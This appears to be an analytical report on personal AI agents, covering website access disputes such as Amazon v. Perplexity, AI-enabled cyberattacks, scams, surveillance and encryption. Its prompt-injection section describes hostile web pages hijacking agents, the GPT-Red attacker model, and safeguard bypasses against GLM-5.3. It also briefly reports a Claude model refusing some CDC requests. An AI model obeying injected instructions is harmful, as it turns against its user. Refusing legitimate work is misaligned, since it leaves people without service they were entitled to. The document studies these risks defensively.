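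Switching agents may get harder, because one that has learned a user's habits over several years will do better than a new one. The large companies can also connect their agents to products people already use. Colville's article accompanying the Open Markets Institute report *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers* lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. Many of them steer users towards the company's other services. So competition probably does constrain providers now, while most people are choosing their first agent, but will constrain them less later.

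### What an agent needs from a website

Even a perfectly loyal agent has to work through other companies' systems, and their owners can stop it at several points.

| What the agent needs | How the website's owner can refuse |
|---|---|
| To load the page | Block automated traffic or demand proof that the visitor is human |
| To log in as the user | Forbid the sharing of passwords, ask for a code by phone, or close the account |
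| To read the user's data | Offer no download, or leave out the records that matter |
| To buy, claim or cancel | Reject the request or accept it only by phone |

Websites used to control automated visitors fairly easily. Most bots obeyed a file of instructions that the website published, and websites recognised others by how fast they clicked or by the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe how agents overcame these defences. A modern agent can operate an ordinary browser where the user is already logged in, and can imitate human mouse movements. Websites have responded with stronger tests for human visitors, and agent developers have found ways round them.

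A safer way to log in is through OAuth, a standard that lets a website issue an agent its own limited pass. The pass might allow the agent to read a claim but not to change the bank details. The user never hands over a password and can cancel the pass at any time. But if the insurer won't issue passes, the policyholder has to let her agent use her own login, which gives it far more power than it needs.

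### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading legal case on access concerns Comet, a Perplexity browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. About a year before it sued, Amazon had reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its agents off the site. Perplexity agreed, then started sending them again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal letter, and sued in November 2025.

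Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information from them, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026, a judge in California called it a close question but granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

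Outside groups took both sides in the appeal. The digital rights group EFF, joined by Mozilla and others, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, filed in support of Amazon.

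On 4 August, three judges unanimously threw out the injunction. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool, and wrote that a tool, however advanced, isn't a person who can break this law.

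The judges gave two further reasons for caution, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and this law is partly criminal. Amazon's reading of the law could also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. A similar claim under California law failed because it also depended on who had accessed the computers.

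Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). That decided only the injunction, and the case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed a new complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling relied on a particular account of how the Assistant works, so a finding that the account was wrong could matter a great deal.

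### From hacking law to contract law

The ruling protects users less than it might seem to. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision but notes that it is narrow. Commenting on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what happens to Perplexity's users, since Amazon might bring claims against them if they are the ones accessing Amazon.

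A company seems unlikely to sue a single shopper, since closing the account is much cheaper. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X has threatened to ban users who experiment with automated access. The threat alone could deter people who depend on an account for work or medicine.

Amazon's new complaint against Perplexity relies on contract law, and so does its block on Meta's Muse, which began the evening before. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, but Meta declined. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site then saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions the shoppers had agreed to. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

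Muse and Dots might also be in a weaker position than Comet under hacking law. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. But Muse runs on its provider's computers, and so does the browser that Dots use. Amazon could argue that the providers, unlike Perplexity, enter its systems themselves. The August ruling therefore offers the most protection to agents that run on the user's own machine, which are also the agents that users control most fully.

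The older law against trespassing on someone's equipment could also help websites. In a 2000 case, eBay used it to stop a company whose software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in 2003, California's highest court rejected a similar claim by the chipmaker Intel against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because the messages hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. A website using this law against agents therefore has to show real harm.

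### Are platforms right to refuse?

Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which is expected to operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that users' passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. If Meta is right, the danger is smaller than Amazon suggests, but Amazon can't easily check. A shop has a legitimate reason to worry about fraud if it can't tell an agent from a thief with a stolen password.

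Agents can also be expensive to serve. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If a tenth of a site's visitors switched to such agents, its traffic would nearly triple:

0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9.

They also consider it legitimate to restrict agents to protect third parties' privacy, prevent purchases of controlled substances, or keep some places, such as support groups, for humans.

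But Amazon also has commercial reasons. SiliconANGLE points out that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if people stop looking at its pages. It also has its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which became part of the search bar by default in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon also objects that other agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without taking their shopping history into account. Some customers may miss the personalised suggestions, but others may have chosen an agent to avoid them.

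Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising justifies a ban on agents, since the law already lets people use ad blockers. They recognise that websites need some income, and suggest that agents could make small payments for content. Their position seems fair to a shop, which earns money when an agent buys something. It is harder on a news site that depends on advertising, which may explain why publishers sided with Amazon.

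Some sellers have reasons to welcome agents. In an interview for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells car-buying agents, argues that a dealer who answers agents will win customers from one who refuses. Walmart is building a way for approved agents to see its stock and place orders. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, have announced a Personal Agent Protocol that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. Shefska has an interest in the outcome, but competition should open many shops to agents. It will do much less for the policyholder, because her insurer already has her premium and gains nothing by making appeals easier.

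### A right to act through an agent

Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. They compare this to medicine, where a relative may decide for a patient who can't, and ignoring the relative means ignoring the patient. Platforms could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that would work. For example, a website overloaded with traffic could limit the number of requests but not ban agents.

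One objection is that websites can already forbid customers to share an account with a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend, unlike an agent, might otherwise have paid for an account. This reply is strong for an agent that serves only its user, but weaker for Muse, because Meta may collect data and fees from each visit. A right that covered only agents with a duty of loyalty would avoid this weakness.

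They also want agents to identify themselves and platforms to disclose which agents they block. The law needs to impose these duties together. If Perplexity had identified the Assistant, it would have been easy to block, so developers have little reason to identify their agents unless the law also limits blocking.

Current US law offers only partial support. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could find a company deceptive if it sells a service as fully accessible but secretly hampers customers' agents. That wouldn't stop a company from blocking them openly. Competition law is also hard to use, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, published by Lawfare, Boulos (2025) adds that antitrust law corrects only abuses of monopoly, whereas companies of all kinds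 refuse access. He cites Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop an AI search company from using data in its messaging service, Slack.

Boulos therefore proposes a specific right of access to one's own data and to the systems people depend on, whatever tool they use. The ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill, would provide part of this right by requiring large platforms to build interfaces through which third-party agents could examine, and potentially remove, the personal data those platforms hold. One of its sponsors, Senator Mark Warner, also released a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026. Boulos works for Imbue, a company that builds tools for personal agents, and is one of Pattison's co-authors, so the Boulos and Pattison proposals aren't independent. But the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF, which don't sell agents, also opposed Amazon's use of hacking law.

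### Loyalty, portability and gatekeepers

A right of access would let a disloyal agent into more places, so the proposals for loyalty matter just as much. Under long-established law, a human agent such as a broker owes the client loyalty, care and obedience. Software can't owe duties, so the law would have to place them on the provider. A strict version would forbid the provider to take any money from sellers. A milder one might require it to charge every seller the same fee, which would remove the reason to prefer one seller over another. But the provider would still earn more when the user buys something than when they buy nothing, and it might leave out sellers that refuse to pay.

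Someone would also have to enforce a duty of loyalty. A regulator with access to the provider's fee records could send the provider's agent thousands of test requests and check whether sellers who paid the provider more appeared more often. Individual users could not prove this from their own purchases.

Kapoor and colleagues want existing data portability rules to cover agents from the start, so that users can switch to a competitor and take along what their agent has learned about them. A list of past purchases is easy to move, but it is less clear how to transfer what an agent has learned about when its user would accept a compromise, particularly if the new agent uses a different model.

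Some proposals target the largest companies. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already places special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Colville fears that a dominant agent provider could become a more powerful gatekeeper than Amazon, Google or Apple is now, charging sellers excessive commissions and influencing which news people read. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators could stop large platforms from controlling agents in sensitive areas such as banking and health care. They think the United States is unlikely to adopt much regulation of this kind.

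### What running your own agent solves

Running an open-weight agent at home removes the provider and most of the conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the agent reliable. The model may have learned in training to prefer certain brands, and sellers can still try prompt injection, which may work better on a home model that is weaker than the best models. But no provider profits from these failures, and the user can replace the model if the failures become serious.

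A website's owner can refuse access to a loyal agent as easily as to a disloyal one. An agent on a home computer may be harder to detect, since it uses the same browser and internet connection as its user, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning favours such an agent. But the user has still agreed to the site's terms and risks losing the account.

New standards could make this worse. If shops admit only approved agents, whoever approves them may leave out an agent that a household has set up itself. Meta, with its millions of users, can negotiate access with Walmart, but an individual can't. The companies best able to secure access are therefore often those with the most commercial ties to sellers. A credential that any user could obtain cheaply would help if the law required platforms to accept it.

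Until then, users can do the blocked steps themselves. If the insurer's website blocks the policyholder's agent, she can download her records, let the agent write the appeal, and send it herself. That is easy enough for a single appeal but wouldn't be practical for hundreds of price checks a day, so blocking does the most damage to the constant comparison shopping that might otherwise put pressure on sellers.

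## Can agents protect people from AI-equipped attackers and state surveillance?

Insurers and shops mostly stay within the law when they deal with a customer's agent. People also face criminals who want to steal their savings and governments that may want to know who they talk to, and both now have AI. An agent can help with updates, passwords and suspicious messages to guard against criminals, but the companies that supply people's software have to provide much of the protection. An agent can't hide much from a government, because other organisations hold most of the records.

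### One skill for attack and defence

A model finds a flaw in a program by reading the code and looking for a way to make the program do something its developers never intended. A defender who learns of the flaw writes a patch to fix it, while an attacker writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. Both need to find the flaw first, so a model that gets better at finding flaws helps both.

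*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected defenders at first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

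Firefox is an example of what a supplier can do with such a model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the browser's developers used AI to search for ways out of the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The AI covered this part of the browser much more thoroughly than older automated tools had. Some of its attacks failed because Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox's design to rule out one whole type of escape, instead of repairing each case as researchers reported it.

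Patches can help attackers too, because the difference between the old code and the new shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Axios adds that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched yet. IT staff often have to test a patch before they install it, and many patches require taking a system offline.

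Even people who install every update immediately can be exposed, because developers sometimes publish a fix in their code before they ship it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, could exploit this patch gap. They gave it up to 48 hours and only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It broke into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the compute cost about $1,000 per version.

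An attacker can use one exploit on everybody who visits the page. If it hit 10,000 people before the update arrived, $1,000 would come to ten cents per victim. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including the work of building a realistic test environment, so a first attack could cost closer to $10 per victim. Their attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of compute, though the researchers warn that a better model might succeed.

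### Why individuals depend on their suppliers

Lohn gives no single answer on whether AI will favour attack or defence, but points out that the target of an attack and its defender are often different organisations. A company may buy antivirus software from one firm and rely on others to fix the programs it uses. People at home depend even more on outside suppliers, so some of the defensive advantages Lohn lists belong mainly to those suppliers.

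| Argument in Lohn's collection | How it applies to a person at home |
|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | The supplier mostly does this, since it designs the phone and the browser |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Few people do, though an agent could watch for strange logins |
| Defence can be resilient | A backup restores lost photos, but nothing makes a leaked medical file secret again |
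| Attackers need only one success | A person may have dozens of accounts, and whoever controls the email account can often reset the others |
| Defence has more bureaucracy | A person can install an update without asking a committee |

The last row is the most encouraging for personal agents. An agent could install updates overnight, replace reused passwords, turn on two-factor authentication and warn its user when a router no longer gets patches. Most of this doesn't require a frontier model, and an attacker's larger budget doesn't make an installed patch less effective.

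But much of what people want to protect isn't on their own devices. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that AI could help well-funded defenders while leaving most companies worse off. Large technology companies can use AI to find flaws before they release a product, and their customers benefit without doing anything. The paper contrasts these companies with "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

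These businesses have partly relied on not being worth an attacker's time. An attack pays if

p × G > C,

where p is its chance of success, G is what the attacker gains from a success and C is the cost of trying. Suppose a small clinic's records are worth $2,000 to a criminal and an attack has a 10% chance of success, for an expected gain of $200. A skilled hacker who would need two days has better things to do. An AI agent that costs $50 makes the attack profitable, and it can try every clinic in the country. Murphy and Stone think that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited cybercrime more than a shortage of weak targets, so they expect many more attacks as AI replaces that labour.

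AISI's tests give some idea of C. A 100-million-token attempt to break into one of its simulated company networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models didn't get as far. Real attacks may cost more, since the simulated networks had no staff or software defending them.

The policyholder with the refused scan may therefore end up with a safer phone but a medical file that is easier to steal. Her agent can keep the phone up to date, but it can't patch the clinic's server. The clinic may also spend too little on security because, as Murphy and Stone note, a company rarely has to pay for the harm a data breach does to consumers.

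Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) raises the possibility that organisations could use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, instead of waiting for their suppliers to do it. A household agent might eventually do this for open-source programs, but it would be harder on a phone that runs only software its maker has approved. A bad patch could also break the program or add a new flaw. A clinic seems more likely than the policyholder to use an agent this way, but the policyholder would still benefit.

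### What the cyber lag buys

The four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills give defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anybody can download similar abilities without the same safeguards. The window protects a user only if

time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix < lag.

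If the three steps take two months, one month and two months, a six-month lag leaves a month to spare, but a four-month lag leaves the user exposed for a month. Early access mainly shortens the first step. The more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing are a good result for defenders, but each flaw still endangers a supplier's customers until the supplier fixes it and they install the fix.

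Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which can build exploits, in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 followed only four months later with strong exploit-building abilities of its own. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. But Ament and colleagues also met no refusals from any company hosting GLM-5.3, and they presented their work only as a security exercise. Even good safeguards would give limited protection, because people who have the model's weights can remove the safeguards.

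The same downloads also help defenders. A small software company that Anthropic would never have invited into Project Glasswing can now run GLM-5.3 on its own code. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to get ready. Uren agrees with their reasoning that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious users.

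Once both sides have similar models, speed matters more. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build its exploits. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them. That would protect people at home without requiring anything from them or their agents. Suppliers with early access to the next closed model also get another period with a better model than attackers have, though they have to keep using the model because their programs keep gaining new code and new flaws.

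### Scams and the agents that screen them

Scammers don't need a software flaw if they can persuade the victim to send money. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. This makes it hard to tell how much an AI filter for calls and messages reduces people's losses. A filter's maker can count the messages it blocks, but can't tell how many would have fooled someone.

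A filter can also block messages that people need. Suppose someone gets 1,000 messages a month, ten of which are scams, and a filter catches 95% of the scams and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop nine or ten scams and about ten genuine messages. If one of the genuine messages was the policyholder's notice that her appeal was due on Friday, the filter could cost her $2,000. An agent that holds a suspicious message and asks its user about it is safer than one that deletes it, but the user could still fall for the scam.

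Attackers can test their messages against popular filters before sending them. If a criminal can rent the same filter the victim uses, more compute lets the criminal try more messages until one gets through. The outcome depends on how much compute each side has relative to the other, and the criminal can reuse a successful message on thousands of people.

An agent can avoid that contest by checking a claim through a separate channel. If a caller with a familiar voice asks for an urgent transfer, the agent can insist on calling back on a number it already has. Imitating the voice better doesn't help the caller pass that check. A bank could apply the same principle by delaying large payments to new accounts. These rules delay honest people somewhat, but even a weak agent can follow them, and they should keep working as scammers get better models.

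### Prompt injection

A personal agent also gives attackers something new to attack. Through prompt injection, a hostile web page can turn an agent against its user, and the agent may have access to the user's email, files and bank account. This is hard to prevent because the agent receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and has to work out which text it should obey. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that a user's request outranks anything on a web page, but the training doesn't always work.

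OpenAI built a model to look for such failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes training an attacker against many defending models at once. The attacker earned rewards for making defenders misbehave, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their original tasks. The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also found more working attacks than human testers did in scenarios from a 2025 competition, and it manipulated a real vending machine run by AI.

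Attackers succeeded more often when they made more attempts, and their success rate rose faster when they could learn from each failure than when they made the same number of independent attempts. A criminal who rents the same agent as the victim can practice attacks on it in much the same way. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks better than any of OpenAI's earlier models, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

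Even a low success rate adds up. If each hostile page has a chance p of hijacking an agent and the agent reads n of them, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

assuming the attempts are independent. With p at 0.5% and ten hostile pages a month, the chance over a year is about 45%. Attempts may not be independent in practice. Millions of people use agents built on the same model, so a page that fools one agent may fool a great many of them, and a single fix can then protect them all.

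People who rent an agent benefit from the provider's work on defence. OpenAI, for example, used as much compute for GPT-Red as for some of its largest training runs of a similar kind, and every user of the resulting model benefits. A household that runs an open-weight model gets whatever resistance to attacks the developer trained into it. Attackers can download the same model and practise attacks on it as often as they like without a provider noticing. Running an agent at home reduces the risk from a disloyal provider but may increase the risk from criminals.

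Users of either kind can limit the damage by giving the agent less power. An agent that compares insurers doesn't need the password to a savings account. Spending limits enforced by the bank still work after an attacker takes control of the agent, and they also protect against bad bargains. But each limit makes the agent less useful, and if the agent asks for approval too often, its user will get used to approving everything.

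### What AI adds to state surveillance

Governments could already collect far more data than their staff could read. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but he argues that powerful AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

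Much of the change comes from the lower cost of reading. Kimi K2.6 could read a file as long as the policyholder's appeal for the same $1.20, or about $410 million for a file on each of 340 million Americans. If a human analyst spent a day on each file, at $400 a day, the same work would cost $136 billion. The comparison is rough, since the government would have to pay for the data as well as for reading it, but it suggests that a large agency could now afford to watch everyone. If prices fell further, a smaller agency could too.

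AI also makes it easier to link records and put names to them. Suppose an agency has a set of records without a name, and knows k facts about the person from them. If each fact is true of a share p of the population and the facts are independent, the expected number of people who match by chance is

N × p^k,

where N is the population. With N at 340 million and each fact true of one person in 100, four facts leave about three people. A fifth leaves 0.03, so the person the agency is looking for will usually be the only match. The facts could be as ordinary as a home district, an employer, a gym and a favourite shop.

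If a surveillance system searches a population of 340 million for 1,000 real suspects and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people, it will flag about 340,000 of them. A personal agent might help someone wrongly flagged find out what went wrong and challenge the mistake, if the agency has to tell people it has flagged them.

### What an agent can and cannot hide

An agent can reduce how much new data companies collect. It can refuse tracking cookies, revoke an app's access to the user's location, choose services that store less data, and send deletion requests to data brokers. Many people never do these tedious jobs. Doing them can also reduce the data available for governments to buy from brokers.

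But an agent can't hide a face from a street camera or a salary from the tax authority. The phone company has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call, and banks keep records of payments. Friends upload photographs and contact lists. The agent also can't get back data that a broker has already sold.

The linking calculation shows why hiding only some facts often fails. If an agency has eight facts about somebody and an agent hides three, the other five are still enough to single that person out. Hiding a fact can even help the agency. If only one person in 1,000 keeps their location private, knowing that someone does so narrows the search more than any of the ordinary facts did. Privacy settings that a phone maker turns on for everybody avoid this problem, which is another reason suppliers matter more than individual agents.

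An agent also creates a new record of its user. A government that obtained what a rented agent had stored about its user's health, debts, politics and plans would have less need to piece together scattered records. An agent that runs at home doesn't leave such a record with a provider.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Even if individuals can hide so little, a company that supplies AI to a government might limit how the government uses it. Anthropic tried to do this with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The dispute has led to two conflicting court rulings.

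Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the U.S. defence department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

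The disagreement was partly about whether the law is a sufficient limit. The department did not ask to break the law, but Amodei objected that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, so one could reply that elected officials should decide how to change the law.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws.

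The District Court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that there was no good reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that restricted models would shut down during a military operation. That concern has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, before Anthropic resolved the problem.

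On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

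Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the limit on surveillance. The District Court ruled in its favour but noted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns. A January memorandum also requires every contract for AI services to allow any lawful use. The department could also run an open-weight model, whose developer would have no practical way to stop it.

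The restriction was weak even while it was in force. The court found that it was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. The government's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Training a model to refuse surveillance tasks would create a stronger barrier, but would also strengthen the government's argument that it can't rely on the model.

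Refusing had some effect, since the department lost a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities" and the terms of its contracts became a public issue. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company argues that the appeals ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier with less money or fewer other customers would find it harder to refuse.

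Amodei notes that the government's purchase of personal records has met opposition from both parties in Congress. If Congress required a warrant for such purchases, the rule would apply whichever model an agency used, and whether or not a supplier was willing to lose the agency as a customer. It would also protect people who have no agent. Somebody would still have to check that agencies obeyed it, since people rarely know that a government has bought their records.

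## Why has encryption protected individuals for so long, and does the case carry over?

Governments can learn a lot about people from records that other organisations hold, but they often can't read an encrypted message. A free messaging app can encrypt a text so well that nobody could guess the key, even with every computer in the world. For decades, people with almost no compute have used encryption to keep far richer opponents from reading their messages, so it is the obvious precedent for anyone who hopes that personal agents will protect individuals.

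### The arithmetic of guessing

Encryption uses a key, which is a long random number, to turn readable data into gibberish. In symmetric encryption, the same key turns it back. An attacker who has the gibberish but not the key can try every possible key until one works. A key of k bits (binary digits) has 2^k possible values, so an attacker who makes g guesses a second needs at most

2^k / g

seconds. Each extra bit doubles that time. The table assumes 10^18 guesses a second.

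| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | A millionth of a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^13 years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | About 4 × 10^51 years |

On average the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, which makes no practical difference for the last two rows. If one guess takes 1,000 simple operations, making 10^18 guesses a second would take about 500,000 H100s. All the AI chips in the world could guess perhaps a hundred times faster and would still need about 100 billion years to try every 128-bit key. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, estimates that such a search would also take enough energy to boil all the water on earth.

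A longer key adds little work for the user's device. AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Moving to the longer key therefore gives the device 40% more work, while multiplying the attacker's work by 2^128. Adding just 29 bits to a key is enough to cancel the advantage of Google's whole fleet, which has nearly 500 million times the compute of a $20 subscriber's share.

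Faster hardware helps attackers very little. World AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If guessing speed somehow grew at that rate, attackers could search keys 1.7 bits longer each year, and in about 2051 they could try all 128-bit keys within a year. A user who had moved to 256-bit keys would be safe from such a search for another 74 years.

All this assumes a random key. A six-digit phone code has only a million possibilities, and ten guesses a second would find it within 28 hours, so phones slow down or lock after a few wrong attempts.

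The arithmetic also applies only to guessing keys. An attacker who finds a mathematical shortcut doesn't have to try every key, and cryptographers trust a cipher mainly because many clever people have failed to find a shortcut for it. AES has held up well so far. An attack published in 2011 reduced the work of breaking the full cipher by only a factor of about four.

Public-key encryption gives an attacker more to work with. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a mathematically related private key, which decrypts it. In principle, an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. With RSA, the oldest widely used system, this would mean finding the prime factors of an enormous number. With elliptic-curve cryptography, the attacker knows the start and end points of a calculation on a curve and has to find how many steps lie between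 them. For many such systems, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem. But Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that how hard that problem is remains an open question.

### How strong encryption reached ordinary people

Until the 1970s, strong encryption belonged mostly to governments and banks, and two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other privately. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman removed that obstacle in 1976 by publishing the idea of public-key cryptography. Three researchers at MIT devised RSA a year later. British intelligence had made similar discoveries a few years earlier and kept them secret, but it could not stop others from finding and publishing them.

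In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so exporters needed a licence. After PGP spread abroad over the internet, federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. During that time, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the government was much less willing to restrict books. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Even if they had charged Zimmermann, they couldn't have recalled the copies people already had.

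The export rules limited most software sold abroad to 40-bit keys. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. The following year, EFF found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By then, American software companies were complaining about lost foreign sales, and online shops needed safe card payments. The courts added pressure. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, while the case was still in court.

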